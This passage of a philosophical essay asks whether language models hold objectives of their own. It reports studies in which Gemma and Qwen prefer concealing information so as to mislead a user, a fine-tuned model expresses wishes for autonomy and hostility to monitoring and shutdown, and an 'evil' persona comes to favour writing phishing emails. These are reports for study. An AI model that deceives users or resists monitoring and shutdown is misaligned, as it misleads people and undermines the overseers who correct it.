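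His own experiments provide part of the evidence. Averaged over different wordings, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 points higher when Amy didn't already know where the information came from, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models' preferences therefore depended partly on whether an answer could mislead her, although the size of the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. But both models were much less inclined to conceal when the prompt gave them only a motive than when it also described how, by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Much of the strategy thus came from the prompt, and the rest could have come from training.

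Shkolnikov argues that we never need to suppose that a model has an objective of its own, because training and the prompt together determine its behaviour, apart from random sampling. This argument may exclude too much, since a person would still have aims even if genes, upbringing and circumstances explained everything she did. Shkolnikov himself allows that a Venus flytrap can have agency, although its objective came from natural selection. A system can therefore have an objective of its own that originated elsewhere.

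For the flytrap, he emphasises persistent internal state that the environment doesn't fully specify. A trained network has something like this, because its parameters stay the same when the prompt changes. So an aim that training has built into the parameters is a better candidate for being the system's own than one that appears only in the prompt. Similarly, a waiter who is polite because of how his parents raised him will be polite on the bus home, but one who is only following the restaurant's script may not be.

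List points out that courts hold people responsible without asking whether they controlled everything that formed their characters. But an outside influence can also leave someone with aims that aren't his own, as in Fischer and Ravizza's cases of brainwashing. The difference depends partly on what the person can do with the aim afterwards. A girl whose parents teach her to keep promises will discover that promises can be hard to keep and sometimes conflict with kindness. As an adult, she may reject the rule, make exceptions to it or keep it for reasons her parents never gave. A trained objective would be a model's own in a similar way if the model applied it in new situations, weighed it against other aims and could revise it for good reasons.

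It matters whether we attribute a preference to the network as a whole or to the character it plays. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for composing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" character, the signal became strong for phishing. So the preference against phishing seems to belong to the assistant character rather than the whole network.

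### The character that training aims at

At least one developer is trying to produce such a character, not just a collection of acceptable answers. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Anthropic bases Claude's later training on a document called Claude's Constitution, which describes a character and a set of values. Training Claude on this basis doesn't show that Anthropic has succeeded in producing that character.

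Evidence of success has to come from how models behave and what happens inside them. The results from Lu and colleagues are encouraging, because the model they followed through a long conversation left its assistant character only gradually, as the user kept asking about its experience. When they limited how far its internal activity could move from that character, it no longer claimed to be conscious. But they studied Gemma, Qwen and Llama, so their results are only indirect evidence about Claude. The results also show that a user can talk a model out of the character its developer intended.

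Further training can change a model's character quickly. Chua and colleagues trained a model on 600 short answers in which it claimed to be conscious. It also began to express a desire for autonomy and negative attitudes towards monitoring and shutdown. The model had generalised well beyond its examples, as a child does when she learns honesty from a few stories. But if an adult's values changed this much after she read a few hundred sentences, we would wonder whether the new values were really hers.

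Researchers could look for a more settled character by giving Claude a temporary role whose values conflict with those in the constitution. They would ask for its verdict on the man before, during and after the role. If Claude returned to its original verdict afterwards, they could remove that verdict from the transcript and repeat the test, to check that Claude wasn't copying what it wrote earlier. They could then give it a good argument against the verdict. A character that returned after the role but changed its verdict because of the argument would have a better claim to its values than one that kept whichever values it was given last.
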